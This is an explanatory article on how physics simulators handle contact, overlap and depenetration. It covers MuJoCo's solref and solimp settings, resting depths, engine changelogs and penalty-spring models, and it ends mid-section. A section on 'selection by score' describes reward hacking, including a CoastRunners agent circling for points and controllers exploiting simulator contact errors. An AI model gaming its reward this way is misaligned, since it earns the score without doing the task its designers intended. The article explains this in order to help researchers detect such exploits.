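# How learned controllers exploit soft contact and false bounce in physics simulators

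## What happens when simulated bodies touch, and why does it matter to a learned controller?

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move, collide and come to rest. Robotics researchers train controllers in simulators because falls there don't damage robots and the software can run faster than the real world. Many simulators let bodies overlap slightly when they touch and then push them apart, and a controller trained only to score well can learn to use that push. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe simulated soft creatures whose lowest cells sank into the floor between two updates of the simulator. The simulator then forced the cells back up, and those pushes made the creatures drift across the ground.

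### One time step

A physics engine advances the simulated world in short jumps, and the length of one jump is the time step, $h$. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audits robot benchmarks that use time steps of 2 or 4 milliseconds, where each controller action lasts tens of steps. Other set-ups are coarser. *InterPrior* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids to handle objects, advances its simulator 60 times a second, and its controller acts 30 times a second.

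A physics simulator repeats the same sequence at every time step. *Computation*, the mathematical chapter of the MuJoCo manual, divides this sequence into 26 stages. In the core stages, MuJoCo, an engine that many robotics researchers use, works out where every body is, discards the pairs that are too far apart to touch, and runs a geometric test on the rest. For each pair, the test returns a signed distance, which is positive if there is a gap, zero if the surfaces just meet, and negative if the shapes overlap. The size of a negative distance is the penetration depth, in metres. The test also returns the point where the bodies meet and the contact normal, which is the direction in which a force would separate them.

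Errors can enter when the simulator generates contact points, before it calculates forces. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Erleben in which none of eight methods for generating contact points gave correct results in every test. The force calculation cannot correct these errors on its own.

Forces come next. The engine adds up gravity, motor torques and the rest, finds the acceleration the bodies would have if nothing touched, and then computes the contact forces that alter it. With the resulting acceleration $a$ it updates the velocity $v$, and with the new velocity it updates the position $q$:

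$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

The engine tests for contact before it moves anything and does not test again until the next step, so one body can move into another before the engine detects contact. For example, a ball might begin a 4 ms step 1 mm above the floor, falling at 2 m/s, in an engine that applies contact force only once shapes overlap. Because the ball and floor don't overlap when the engine tests them, it applies no contact force. Gravity raises the ball's speed to 2.04 m/s, and the ball travels 8.2 mm, ending the step 7.2 mm below the floor's surface.

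The overlap that can build up in one step is roughly speed times time step, so a shorter step reduces it but requires more computing for the same stretch of simulated time. According to MuJoCo's manual, the time step is perhaps the single most important setting a user can adjust, because a step that is too long makes the simulation unstable and one that is too short wastes processor time. Some engines also account for where bodies will be at the end of the step. In the formulation that Beker and colleagues start from, the contact force must leave each approaching point at or above the surface when the step ends, which would have stopped the ball in time. This helps only if the solver gets an accurate answer, which takes a lot of computing when contact is rigid.

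### Why engines accept some overlap

A hard contact model aims to allow no overlap and solves for the force that prevents it. Its central rule, the Signorini condition, says that the gap $d$ and the normal force $f$ can never be negative and that at least one of them must be zero:

$$d \ge 0, \qquad f \ge 0, \qquad f\,d = 0$$

Bodies push only when they touch, and they never pull. But the gap between them does not determine the force. A cup resting on a table has a gap of zero and a contact force of perhaps 3 N. If someone leans on the cup, the gap is still zero, but the force may be 300 N. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) draws this relation as an infinitely steep graph. Because an engine cannot calculate the force from the positions, it has to solve for force and motion together, and the answer jumps whenever a contact opens or closes.

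Contacts also affect one another. A push on one leg of a table changes the velocity at the other three feet, so the engine has to find all four forces at once. In the notation of Beker and colleagues the contact velocities at the end of the step are

$$v^+ = v_f + G f h,$$

where $v_f$ is what the velocities would be without contact forces and the matrix $G$ records how a push at each contact moves every other. For a rigid four-legged table the solution is not even unique: many ways of sharing the load among the legs produce the same motion. Friction adds a further choice at each contact, stick or slide, and the choice depends on the very velocity the engine is trying to find. MuJoCo's manual points out that the standard hard formulation with friction is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, though it concedes that this is a statement about the worst case.

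Compliant, or soft, contact gets round much of this by letting the push between bodies depend on how far they overlap. The simplest version is a penalty spring, a spring and damper placed at the contact:

$$f = k\,d_p + c\,\dot d_p$$

Here $d_p$ is the penetration depth, $\dot d_p$ the speed at which it grows, $k$ the stiffness and $c$ the damping. If the formula gives a pulling force, the engine sets the force to zero. Position and velocity now determine the force. This removes the ambiguity for the table, because each leg has its own overlap and therefore its own force.

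The drawback of spring contact is that the bodies overlap. Without damping, a body of mass $m$ that lands at speed $v$ sinks until the spring has absorbed all its kinetic energy, to a depth of $d_p = v\sqrt{m/k}$ if we neglect gravity during the impact. A 1 kg body landing at 1 m/s on a floor with $k = 10{,}000$ N/m sinks 10 mm. On a floor a hundred times stiffer, it sinks 1 mm. *Consistent control of energy dissipation in non-spherical particle contact* (2026) reports the same square-root pattern in simulations. Two successive tenfold increases in stiffness cut the maximum overlap from 5.0 mm to 1.6 mm and then to 0.5 mm, while the error in rebound velocity, measured against rigid impact, fell from 2.40% to 0.24%.

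Making contact stiffer also makes it shorter. The 1 kg body stays in the soft floor for about 31 ms and in the stiff one for about 3 ms, so at a time step of 4 ms the whole stiff collision fits between two updates and the engine cannot follow it. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) explains that compliant contact laws need small time steps, rigid ones need heavy computation, and simulators differ in which approximation they use to avoid these demands.

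One popular approach is to solve for all the contacts together, as a hard model does, but to penalise violations of the contact constraints instead of forbidding them. MuJoCo and the newer engine Genesis both work this way. According to Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model*, the softness is deliberate because it keeps the simulation stable at time steps that would make a hard solver unstable. Speed matters a great deal when training controllers, since Le Lidec and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning needs billions of calls to a simulator. Smoothness matters too, because an optimiser makes better progress when a small change in action produces a small change in outcome.

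MuJoCo's manual also argues that soft contact is realistic, because all real materials deform and designers usually make the parts of a robot that touch things soft. This is true, but it justifies simulated softness only where it resembles the real material's. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo sets its compliance to make the calculation well behaved, with no physical justification for the value. If a simulated steel floor yields like rubber, a controller can learn to use footholds and rebounds that real steel doesn't offer. Simulated contact can also resist too little. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that in tight-fitting assembly a soft contact can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam.

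Bodies still overlap in hard models in practice, because these models usually find the forces by repeated approximation and stop after a fixed number of rounds. *DeVI* (2026), a system for simulated hands, identifies this as a source of leftover overlap, which gets worse when many fingers touch an object within the same step. *InterPrior* allows four rounds for positions and one for velocities, and wraps objects in a thin invisible margin to keep hands out of them, which takes less computation than a more accurate solution.

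Every such engine therefore needs depenetration, a correction that moves overlapping bodies apart. Beker and colleagues warn that removing the whole overlap in one step can require large corrective velocities and cause jitter. For example, the ball described earlier needs an upward speed of 1.8 m/s, almost as fast as it fell, to climb 7.2 mm in 4 ms.

Restitution is the ratio of separation speed to approach speed, where 0 means no bounce and 1 means a perfect bounce. Since kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, a bounce with a restitution of 0.5 keeps a quarter of the energy. If the engine leaves the corrective speed in the ball, the restitution is near 0.88, even if the modeller wanted almost no bounce. Spurious restitution is unintended bounce like this, caused by the contact model or its numerical solution.

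### Selection by score

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, to increase the total reward. Artificial evolution achieves a similar result by copying candidate bodies or controllers with random changes, scoring each copy with a fitness function, such as distance walked before falling, and breeding from the best.

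Both procedures judge a policy only by its score. Suppose two walking policies differ only in that one drives its heel 5 mm into the floor and travels 3% farther as a result. Training favours that policy, whether the extra distance comes from better balance or from a mistake in the contact code. A human walker has a sense of what floors are like, but an agent is bound only by what the programmers actually implemented, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) put it in *AI Finds A Way*.

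This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, and it happens when an agent earns reward in an effective way that its designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the reward was flawed. An agent rewarded for points circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and beat human scores by 20% on average without finishing the race. The soft creatures that used the floor's pushes to travel had a sensible enough goal, but the simulator's physics was flawed.

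A contact exploit usually falls under flawed environments, because it earns reward through a contact force that the real system would not supply. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between flawed environments and flawed rewards is fuzzy, because reward and environment jointly define the task. *DeVI*, for instance, responds to overlap between hand and object by penalising the power the hand's joints use, which changes the reward but not the contact model.

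A controller can learn to exploit a simulator error only if it can repeat the actions that cause the error and doing so raises its score. An error that occurs at random, whatever the controller does, only adds noise to the score. Even rare errors can occur often during training, since one that appears once in a million steps appears about a thousand times in a billion. Lehman and colleagues observe that evolution sometimes amplifies even minor flaws in simulated physics. Which flaws a controller can reach depends on the engine's settings, and *Physical AI* lists the time step, the collision geometry, the solver's tolerance and the softness of the constraints.

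### Stored, created and held

A simulated contact force can be unrealistic in more than one way, and the kind of error affects both how a controller could exploit it and how someone could detect the exploit. It is useful to ask whether the error involves energy and, if so, where that energy came from.

Sometimes the controller supplied the energy in a bounce. A 1 kg hopping machine that lands at 1 m/s on the softer floor above sinks 10 mm and stores half a joule in the contact spring, enough to throw it about 5 cm back into the air. The contact returns no more energy than the machine put in. *Effects of modal energy scattering and friction on the resonance mitigation* (2020), a study of vibration absorbers, uses a restitution of exactly 1 in its rigid comparison model because a one-sided contact spring without damping dissipates no energy. Real surfaces store energy too, and a runner on a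 sprung track legitimately benefits from this. Storage becomes an exploit when the simulated floor is meant to represent a hard one, such as concrete, that would have turned that half joule into heat and sound.

Simulated contact can also create energy. The ball that fell 7.2 mm into the floor met no resistance on the way down, yet the engine pushes it all the way back up. Zhou and colleagues measured a drastic case in RoboTwin, a benchmark that runs on the PhysX engine. After a robot arm placed a 10-gram can in a basket and let go, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one physics step, while no part of the robot touched it. Its kinetic energy rose from 0.2 millijoules to 2.4 joules.

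They traced such ejections to a false contact: PhysX reported that the can and the basket wall overlapped, by a median of 21.5 mm, when the two shapes were not touching. Clearing a 21.5 mm overlap in one 4 ms step takes about 5.4 m/s, close to the measured velocity change of 4.36 m/s. No policy had learned to cause these ejections, and they mostly did harm. Of one policy's 44 failures on five container tasks, 40 contained an artifact of this kind. Still, the ejections show how much energy a single correction can add, and in a task that rewarded throwing, the same fault would raise the score.

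A false contact force can hold an object up indefinitely without adding energy, because a force does no work on a body that stays still. Where a fingertip has sunk into an object, contact points on opposite sides of the sunken part can press against each other like a clamp and hold the object, although no finger is squeezing. Zhou and colleagues found objects stuck to a gripper that had already opened, and *Physical AI* lists contacts that stick when they should slide as an artifact a policy can learn to exploit.

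It is hard to say how often learned grasps depend on held support, because the relevant measurement is rarely published. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their training, reports that almost nobody who trains grasping policies publishes how far the hand passes into the object, and that nobody publishes that depth as measured in the physics the policy ran in.

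## How does MuJoCo decide how hard to push overlapping bodies apart?

For each contact, MuJoCo computes an acceleration that would close the overlap smoothly, then finds a force that achieves most of that acceleration, whereas a penalty spring computes force directly from the overlap. A pair of numbers called solref sets how quickly the overlap closes and whether the bodies overshoot, and five numbers called solimp set how strongly the engine enforces the correction. Together, these settings determine how deep a simulated foot sits in the floor while a robot stands still and how far it sinks when the robot lands.

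### The constraint law

Take a single contact without friction, measure everything along the contact normal, and count motion that separates the bodies as positive. MuJoCo's manual then gives the motion, approximately, as

$$a_1 + d\,(b v + k r) = (1-d)\,a_0$$

The acceleration $a_0$ is the two bodies' relative acceleration if the contact supplied no force. For an object lying on a floor, it is gravity, −9.81 m/s². Their relative acceleration with the contact force is $a_1$. The separation velocity is $v$, and $r$ is the signed distance between the surfaces. When the bodies overlap, $r$ is negative and the penetration depth is $|r|$. Here $d$ is the impedance, a number between 0 and 1, rather than the gap as in the earlier hard-contact equations.

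That leaves $k$ and $b$, the stiffness and damping of an imaginary spring. This spring produces an acceleration where a penalty spring produces a force, so $k$ has units of 1/s² and can't be compared with a stiffness in newtons per metre. The acceleration it calls for, $-bv-kr$, is the reference acceleration $a_\text{ref}$. With that name the law becomes a weighted average:

$$a_1 = d\,a_\text{ref} + (1-d)\,a_0$$

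When $d$ is near 1, the bodies follow the imaginary spring almost regardless of what else is pushing them, and when it is near 0, the contact has almost no effect. MuJoCo keeps $d$ between 0.0001 and 0.9999, so a contact is never perfectly rigid.

The average falls out of a small optimisation problem, which MuJoCo's manual states for all contacts at once. For one contact, the engine looks for the force $f \ge 0$ that minimises

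$$\tfrac{1}{2}(A+R)\,f^2 + (a_0 - a_\text{ref})\,f$$

where $A$ is the acceleration that one newton of contact force would produce ($1/m$ for a free body of mass $m$) and $R$ is a regulariser, an added term that makes force costly and so makes the contact soft. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f = (a_\text{ref}-a_0)/(A+R)$, and if that comes out negative the engine applies no force. MuJoCo chooses $R = A(1-d)/d$. Then $A+R = A/d$, and

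$$f = \frac{d}{A}\,(a_\text{ref} - a_0)$$

Adding the acceleration $Af$ to $a_0$ gives back the weighted average.

To see how this differs from a plain spring, suppose a 1 kg body lies motionless 1 mm deep in a floor with MuJoCo's default settings. At that depth $d$ is 0.95 and $k$ is about 2,630 s⁻², so the reference acceleration is 2.63 m/s² upward. The weighted average is 0.95 × 2.63 − 0.05 × 9.81, or about 2.0 m/s² upward. To produce it, the floor pushes with 11.8 N, of which 9.8 N supports the body's weight and 2.0 N accelerates it upward.

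Now someone presses down on the body with 300 N. A penalty spring would not push any harder until the body sank further, because its force depends on the overlap. MuJoCo's contact force jumps to about 297 N at once, because its formula includes $a_0$, which accounts for the applied force. According to MuJoCo's manual, spring-damper contact is undesirable because ignoring the applied force introduces an error at every time step, and constantly correcting these errors makes the simulation unstable.

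The one-contact law is only approximate once contacts interact. $A$ becomes a matrix, like $G$ in the hard model, and MuJoCo sets $R$ using an estimate of $A$'s diagonal rather than its exact value. The compiler computes this estimate once, in the model's starting pose, averaging over directions. The resulting errors are usually modest, according to MuJoCo's manual, but they can grow for long chains of joints that move far from the starting pose. In severe cases the estimate falls close to zero, the contact becomes almost infinitely hard, and the simulation diverges.

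### How solref sets stiffness and damping

The default solref is (0.02, 1), a time constant $\tau$ of 0.02 seconds and a damping ratio $\zeta$ of 1. MuJoCo converts them with

$$b = \frac{2}{d_w\,\tau}, \qquad k = \frac{d(r)}{d_w^2\,\tau^2\,\zeta^2}$$

Here $d(r)$ is the impedance at the current overlap and $d_w$ is its value when the overlap is deep. The formulas divide by $d_w$ because the constraint law multiplies $b$ and $k$ by the impedance again. In a deep contact the factors cancel, and the bodies separate like a damped oscillator with natural frequency $1/(\tau\zeta)$, or 50 radians per second for the defaults. In a shallow contact the impedance is lower, so the bodies separate more slowly, but the damping ratio stays the same.

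A damping ratio of 1 gives critical damping, which means the overlap closes as fast as it can without overshooting. Lower values make the contact bouncy and higher ones make it sluggish. The damping ratio $\zeta$ appears in the formula for the stiffness $k$ but not in the one for the damping $b$, so halving it to get more bounce makes the contact four times as stiff and leaves the damping unchanged.

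A short time constant makes the contact stiff, and stiff contact needs a short time step. MuJoCo therefore has a safeguard called refsafe, on by default, which raises any time constant below twice the time step to that limit. At a time step of 2 ms, the limit is 4 ms, so the default time constant of 20 ms stays the same. At 60 steps per second, the limit is 33 ms, so the engine raises the default to 33 ms, which softens the contact even though the model is unchanged.

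Users can also set the spring directly. If both solref numbers are negative, MuJoCo reads them as minus the stiffness and minus the damping, and uses

$$b = \frac{\text{damping}}{d_w}, \qquad k = \frac{\text{stiffness}\cdot d(r)}{d_w^2}$$

The default pair (0.02, 1) gives the same contact as (−2500, −100) in the direct format, where the two numbers set stiffness and damping independently. A damping of zero gives a perfectly elastic collision, which the positive format can't express. MuJoCo's manual recommends the direct format for system identification, the fitting of a simulator's parameters to measurements of a real machine. The direct format has no time constant for refsafe to limit, so a user who chooses a very stiff spring must also choose a short enough timestep.

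Contact settings can change when a model passes into MuJoCo from other software. Newton, a separate physics engine, can run its models on MuJoCo's solver. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, it converts a shape's stiffness and damping into the positive solref format, but substitutes MuJoCo's defaults if either value is zero or negative. A user who sets damping to zero to get a lossless bounce therefore gets critically damped contact instead.

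### How solimp sets impedance

The five solimp numbers describe a curve of impedance against overlap. Their defaults are 0.9, 0.95, 0.001, 0.5 and 2. The impedance starts at $d_0 = 0.9$ when the surfaces just touch and rises to $d_w = 0.95$ when the overlap reaches the width, 0.001 m. Deeper than that, it stays at 0.95. The last two numbers shape the S-curve in between: the midpoint says where it bends, as a fraction of the width, and the power says how sharply. With the default shape and $x = |r|/\text{width}$,

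$$d = d_0 + (d_w-d_0)\cdot\begin{cases}2x^2 & x \le \tfrac12\\[2pt] 1-2(1-x)^2 & \tfrac12 \le x \le 1\end{cases}$$

A rising curve behaves like a soft layer around a harder core. The default layer is thin and not very soft, since even at first touch the contact cancels 90% of the force pressing the bodies together.

A modeller may have good reason to make contact much softer. If $d_0$ is above zero, the contact force jumps at first touch, which is a problem for an optimiser that follows derivatives. MuJoCo's manual advises setting $d_0$ to 0 for completely smooth dynamics, but the floor then barely resists the first few millimetres of penetration.

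### How deep a body rests

For a body at rest, $v$ and $a_1$ are both zero and $a_0 = -g$. The constraint law reduces to $d\,k\,r = -(1-d)\,g$, so the resting depth is

$$|r| = \frac{g\,(1-d)}{d\,k} = \frac{g\,(1-d)\,d_w^2\,\tau^2\,\zeta^2}{d^2}$$

The depth and $d$ depend on each other, so they have to be solved together, for example by repeated substitution. With the default settings, a first guess of $d = 0.9$ gives a depth of 0.437 mm. At that depth, the solimp curve gives $d = 0.919$, which gives a new depth of 0.339 mm. After a few more rounds, the values settle at $d = 0.913$ and a depth of 0.367 mm.

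The formula does not include mass, so a 100 g can and a 100 kg robot modelled as a single block both sink 0.367 mm, provided each rests on one contact point. In *Convex and analytically-invertible dynamics with contacts and constraints* (2014), Todorov derived the same independence from mass for an earlier version of the engine and described its contacts as "smart spring-dampers" that scale their stiffness with inertia. The default floor's stiffness, measured as weight divided by depth, is about 27,000 N/m under a 1 kg body and 270,000 N/m under a 10 kg one.

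The impedance curve affects how far a body sinks far more than small changes to any other setting. If impedance starts at zero and rises to 0.8 over 10 mm of overlap, with solref at its default, a body sinks 5.55 mm, about fifteen times the default depth. All the depths below are for one contact point under Earth's gravity.

| Contact setting | Impedance at rest | Resting depth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant impedance of 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.04 mm |
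| MuJoCo defaults | 0.913 | 0.37 mm |
| Defaults at 60 steps per second, after refsafe raises the time constant | 0.939 | 0.68 mm |
| Constant impedance of 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.78 mm |
| Impedance rising from 0 to 0.8 over 10 mm | 0.483 | 5.55 mm |

A body resting under gravity alone sinks to the same depth whatever its mass, because gravity accelerates every mass equally. MuJoCo's manual states this independence from mass for any constant external load, which is right only if the load is measured as an acceleration. A force of fixed size pushes a light body deeper than a heavy one because it accelerates the light body more. With a hand pressing down at 300 N, the 1 kg body from the earlier example settles at a depth of 6.2 mm, and a 10 kg body settles at 0.84 mm.

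This matters for robots because a foot is a light object with a heavy one pressing on it. For a contact that carries a steady force $f$, the engine's equations give a depth of

$$|r| = \frac{(1-d)}{d\,k}\,\hat{A} f$$

where $\hat A$ is the engine's estimate of how readily the foot accelerates when pushed. Suppose a 50 kg robot stands on one foot, and the jointed leg makes the foot respond to a push like a free 5 kg mass. Then $\hat A f$ is ten times $g$, and with default settings the foot rests almost 2 mm deep instead of 0.37 mm. With the softer curve in the last row of the table it rests about 9 mm deep. Standing on more contact points spreads the load and reduces the depth.

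Bodies sink deeper when they land than when they rest. In the default contact, a body that arrives at speed $v$ moves like a critically damped oscillator once it is past the thin outer layer, and reaches a maximum depth of $v\tau/e$, where $e$ is 2.718. At 1 m/s, it reaches 7.4 mm, twenty times the resting depth, in about 20 ms. This depth doesn't depend on mass either. On the softer curve, stepping through the same equation gives roughly 12 mm, because the body crosses the first 5 mm at nearly full speed.

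The default floor is stiffer under a standing body than under one that lands on it with speed. It supports a standing 1 kg body as a spring of 27,000 N/m would, because the solver cancels more than 90% of the load before the imaginary spring has to carry any. When the body lands with speed, the imaginary spring alone determines how far it sinks, and for a 1 kg mass that spring's stiffness is only about 2,500 N/m. A modeller who checks the floor by letting a robot stand on it will see a fraction of a millimetre of overlap and could easily conclude that the contact is practically rigid, but a hopping or running robot sinks deeper than this test shows.

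### Which settings a contact actually uses

A MuJoCo model file rarely lists settings for each contact. It describes shapes, called geoms, and a geom that doesn't specify the contact settings solref or solimp inherits them from a defaults class, a block of shared values near the top of the file. If no class sets them, MuJoCo's built-in defaults apply. The line that defines a robot's foot may therefore not show how soft the foot is.

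The contact also depends on the other surface's settings. When two geoms meet, MuJoCo uses the settings of the one with the higher priority. If their priorities are equal, it takes a weighted average, with equal weights by default. If a foot with the soft 0-to-0.8 curve touches a floor with default settings, the contact's impedance rises from 0.45 to 0.875 over 5.5 mm. A free body resting on such a foot sinks 2.6 mm, about half as far as it would if the floor were soft too. The averaging also removes the smoothness the modeller wanted from a starting impedance of zero, because the average starts at 0.45.

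If either geom uses the direct format, MuJoCo takes the smaller of each pair of solref numbers, because averaging a time constant with a negative stiffness would be meaningless. Direct-format values are negative, so a single geom that uses them can set the spring for every contact it makes with geoms of equal priority.

Two other mechanisms set contact parameters without using those of the individual geoms. A file can define a contact between a named pair of geoms, with its own parameters, and a global override can replace the settings of every contact while the simulation runs. The manual suggests using the override to let contacts act at a distance early in an optimisation, so that the optimiser finds a gradient to follow, and then reducing the effect until the final solution is physically realistic. This advice implies that an optimiser will make use of unrealistic contact, and that the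 user should remove it before trusting the result. Someone who trains a policy with fixed soft settings does not remove it.

### Why the designers chose soft contact

Todorov wanted a contact model that an engine could solve quickly and also invert, to compute forces from motion. The usual hard-contact formulation with friction is NP-hard, and it has no inverse because the same motion is compatible with many contact forces. For example, a cup can stay still whether someone leans on it lightly or heavily.

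The regulariser $R$ solves both problems. With many contacts the function to be minimised is

$$\tfrac12 f^{\mathsf T}(A+R)f + f^{\mathsf T}(a_0-a_\text{ref})$$

over all forces that the friction limits allow. $A$ alone can leave many solutions that cost the same, as with the rigid table. $R$ has a positive number for every contact, and adding it gives the function the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. The problem is then convex, which means that an algorithm moving steadily downhill can't get stuck in a false minimum, and the answer is unique.

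In the inverse problem, the user supplies the motion and MuJoCo computes the forces. The matrix $A$ drops out of the equations but $R$ remains, and because $R$ is diagonal, each contact can be solved separately with a formula. Todorov tested this on a simulated humanoid with 27 degrees of freedom. On one processor core, forward simulation with 10 contacts took 0.1 milliseconds per step, while the inverse took 0.03 milliseconds even with 100 contact impulses. If $R$ went to zero, contact would become hard and the inverse would no longer exist.

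This was attractive for planning movements, where an optimiser adjusts a whole trajectory and needs to know at each stage what forces that trajectory would require. Reinforcement learning that treats the simulator as a black box needs only forward dynamics. It still benefits from the speed and stability, but the argument from inverse dynamics doesn't apply, so a researcher who trains that way has less reason to accept the softness unchanged.

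In MuJoCo's soft contact model, a contact can push on bodies that are already separating, friction may remove less energy than it should, and an object can't start to slide without also moving slightly along the contact normal. MuJoCo's manual calls these effects numerically small but undesirable. It then argues that they matter little in practice, because they are errors only if real contact is hard. A real object resting in a soft surface, for example, rises a little when someone pushes it sideways.

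MuJoCo also leaves out the time a soft material takes to recover its shape, as its manual acknowledges. If you press a finger into foam, pull it back quickly and press again, the foam hasn't yet recovered. MuJoCo computes contact force from the present positions, velocities and applied forces, and keeps no record of earlier deformation, so every simulated surface has fully recovered its shape before the next touch. A floor struck by a foot many times a second is therefore more consistent in simulation than a real soft material would be.

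Soft contact can also let an object held by friction slip slowly under a steady load. To correct this, MuJoCo offers an optional extra pass, Noslip, that recalculates the friction forces, treating friction as a hard constraint. The manual describes it as an ad hoc correction that occasionally causes instabilities.

In 2014, Todorov left open how much this matters for realism. He argued from synthetic tests and experience with control that the approximation is accurate, but acknowledged that a systematic analysis for complex robots had still to be done. He added that the only way to validate any such contact model is to measure real robots touching real things, "which is rarely done". Le Lidec and colleagues' complaint that MuJoCo's compliance has no physical justification fits the default values well, because nothing about steel, rubber or concrete produces a time constant of 20 ms for every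 mass. The complaint applies less to the model itself, since a user with measurements can fit solref and solimp to a particular foot and floor, although a model file that keeps the defaults contains no such measurements.

Todorov notes that MuJoCo's two softness parameters are related to ERP and CFM in the older Open Dynamics Engine, though the equations differ.

### Margins and other changes in 2025 and 2026

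Each geom in MuJoCo has a margin, an invisible layer around it. The engine subtracts the margin from the distance before it computes $r$, so with a positive margin, the contact begins to push while the drawn shapes are still apart. A second parameter, gap, extends the distance at which the engine records a contact without applying any force.

Margin and gap both changed meaning in 2026. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), version 3.5.0, released in February, adds the margins of two touching geoms, whereas earlier versions used the larger one. For a foot and a floor that each have a margin of 1 mm, the force used to start at a separation of 1 mm and now starts at 2 mm. With the same model file, a body that rests 0.37 mm deep in the inflated surface used to hover 0.63 mm above the visible floor and now hovers 1.63 mm above it. Version 3.9.0, released in May, redefined how margin and gap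 combine. Models that leave the gap at zero, the vast majority according to the changelog, need no edits for this second change. Anyone who measures penetration from the drawn shapes without allowing for the margin will see no overlap.

Several other releases altered contact without touching the constraint law:

- Version 3.8.0 (April 2026) made the engine return several contact points by default when general convex shapes such as meshes meet. It had often returned one, which is a poor description of a flat foot on a flat floor.
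- Version 3.9.0 (May 2026) added an option, diagexact, that computes the diagonal of $A$ exactly at the current pose. It removes the errors that come from estimating a foot's inertia in the starting pose, and is off unless the user enables it.
- Version 3.11.0 (July 2026) added adhesion, which lets a contact pull up to a force the user sets before it breaks. Until then an ordinary contact could only push. Adhesion leaves the resting depth unchanged.

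MJX and MuJoCo Warp run MuJoCo's physics on graphics processors, which lets researchers simulate thousands of robots at once. MJX is written for the numerical library JAX, and MuJoCo Warp is built on Nvidia's Warp. MJX gained Warp as an optional backend in August 2025, and MuJoCo Warp was officially released in February 2026.

In April 2026, MuJoCo 3.7.0 introduced an integration method for single free-floating bodies that was meant to conserve the kinetic energy of a spinning object exactly. Because the method treated outside forces as constant over each step, bodies gained energy when they were in contact with something. The developers restricted the method in May and replaced it in July with one that slightly damps a tumbling body.

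## How do other engines separate overlapping bodies?

MuJoCo separates overlapping bodies by computing an acceleration, while other engines compute a force, a velocity or a change of position. The choice affects how far a heavy robot sinks into the floor while standing and how fast a sunken foot comes out.

### Penalty springs

A body of mass $m$ resting on a penalty spring of stiffness $k$ sinks until the spring carries its weight:

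$$d_p = \frac{mg}{k}$$

On a floor with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, a 1 kg body sinks 0.1 mm and a 10 kg body sinks 1 mm. With MuJoCo's default contact, both sink 0.37 mm. With a fixed stiffness, the depth also depends on how many contact points the engine generates. According to ArtiSynth's *Contact and Collision*, part of the manual for a biomechanics simulator, the stiffness applies to each contact separately, so the total force grows with the number of contacts. A box resting on four corners sinks a quarter as far as the same box balanced on one point.

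ArtiSynth's manual suggests choosing the damping from the stiffness and mass, as $c = 2\zeta\sqrt{km}$. For a 1 kg body on this floor, critical damping needs 632 N·s/m. If a 10 kg body lands on the same floor with that damping, the damping ratio drops to 0.32 and the body bounces.

Light bodies cause a different problem, because the lightest object in a scene can force a short time step on everything else. In *Soft Constraints*, a tutorial for game programmers, Catto (2011) gives a rule of at least four time steps per oscillation period for the integration method that most engines use. Ignoring damping, a 1 kg body on this floor oscillates with a period of 20 ms, so the step can be up to 5 ms. A 100 g body has a period of 6.3 ms and needs a step of 1.6 ms or less.

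The damper produces odd forces at both the start and end of an impact. When the 1 kg body reaches the floor at 1 m/s, the overlap is still zero but the damping term is already 632 N, so the force jumps immediately from zero to its peak. The body sinks 1.2 mm and then starts to rise. When it is 0.86 mm deep and rising at 0.14 m/s, the damping force cancels the spring force. After that, the formula gives a downward pull of up to 16 N, as if the floor were sticky, unless the engine sets negative forces to zero.

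Hunt and Crossley, in *Coefficient of Restitution Interpreted as Damping in Vibroimpact* (1975), called the linear damper logically untenable because it makes bodies pull on each other just before they separate. They multiplied the damping by the overlap:

$$f = k\,d_p^{\,n} + \lambda\,d_p^{\,n}\,\dot d_p$$

Both terms are zero at zero overlap, so the force is zero when contact begins and when it ends. For a sphere against a plate, the exponent $n$ is 3/2, from Hertz's theory of elastic contact. The law also changes how much energy an impact loses. With a linear damper, the loss grows with the square of the impact speed, as kinetic energy does, so every impact loses the same fraction of its energy. Hunt and Crossley argued that the loss should grow with the cube of the speed, so faster impacts lose a larger fraction.

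Drake, a robotics toolkit that began at MIT, uses this kind of damping with a linear spring:

$$f = k\,d_p\,(1 + \alpha\,\dot d_p)$$

The dissipation $\alpha$ is in seconds per metre. The bracketed term shrinks as the body separates faster and reaches zero at a speed of $1/\alpha$, so the contact force can't push the body out any faster. Drake includes an example model of a bell pepper with a dissipation of 10 s/m, which limits its rebound to 0.1 m/s however hard it lands.

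When two surfaces meet, Drake combines their stiffnesses like springs in series, as $k_1k_2/(k_1+k_2)$. A rubber foot of 10,000 N/m on a floor of 1,000,000 N/m gives a contact stiffness of 9,900 N/m, and 99% of the dissipation value comes from the foot. MuJoCo averages the two surfaces' settings instead.

JaxSim, a robotics engine written in JAX, also uses a Hunt-Crossley model. Its elastic force grows with penetration depth as $d_p^{3/2}$, so depth increases more slowly than mass. At the default stiffness of $10^6$, a 1 kg body resting on one contact point sinks 0.46 mm and a 10 kg body sinks 2.1 mm.

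Engines that solve all contacts together as a convex problem could not use Hunt and Crossley's law until *Irrotational Contact Fields* (2023) introduced a formulation that allows it. The paper also reports a flaw in two earlier convex models, Todorov's and that of SAP, a solver used in Drake: a sliding object glides slightly above the surface. The gap grows with the dissipation and doesn't vanish as the time step goes to zero, although shortening the step is the usual remedy for contact errors.

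### Correcting the velocity

A hard-contact engine can stop two bodies from approaching and still leave them overlapped. Baumgarte stabilisation, named after its inventor, removes the overlap by requiring the bodies to separate at a speed proportional to it:

$$v^+ \ge \frac{\beta\,d_p}{h}$$

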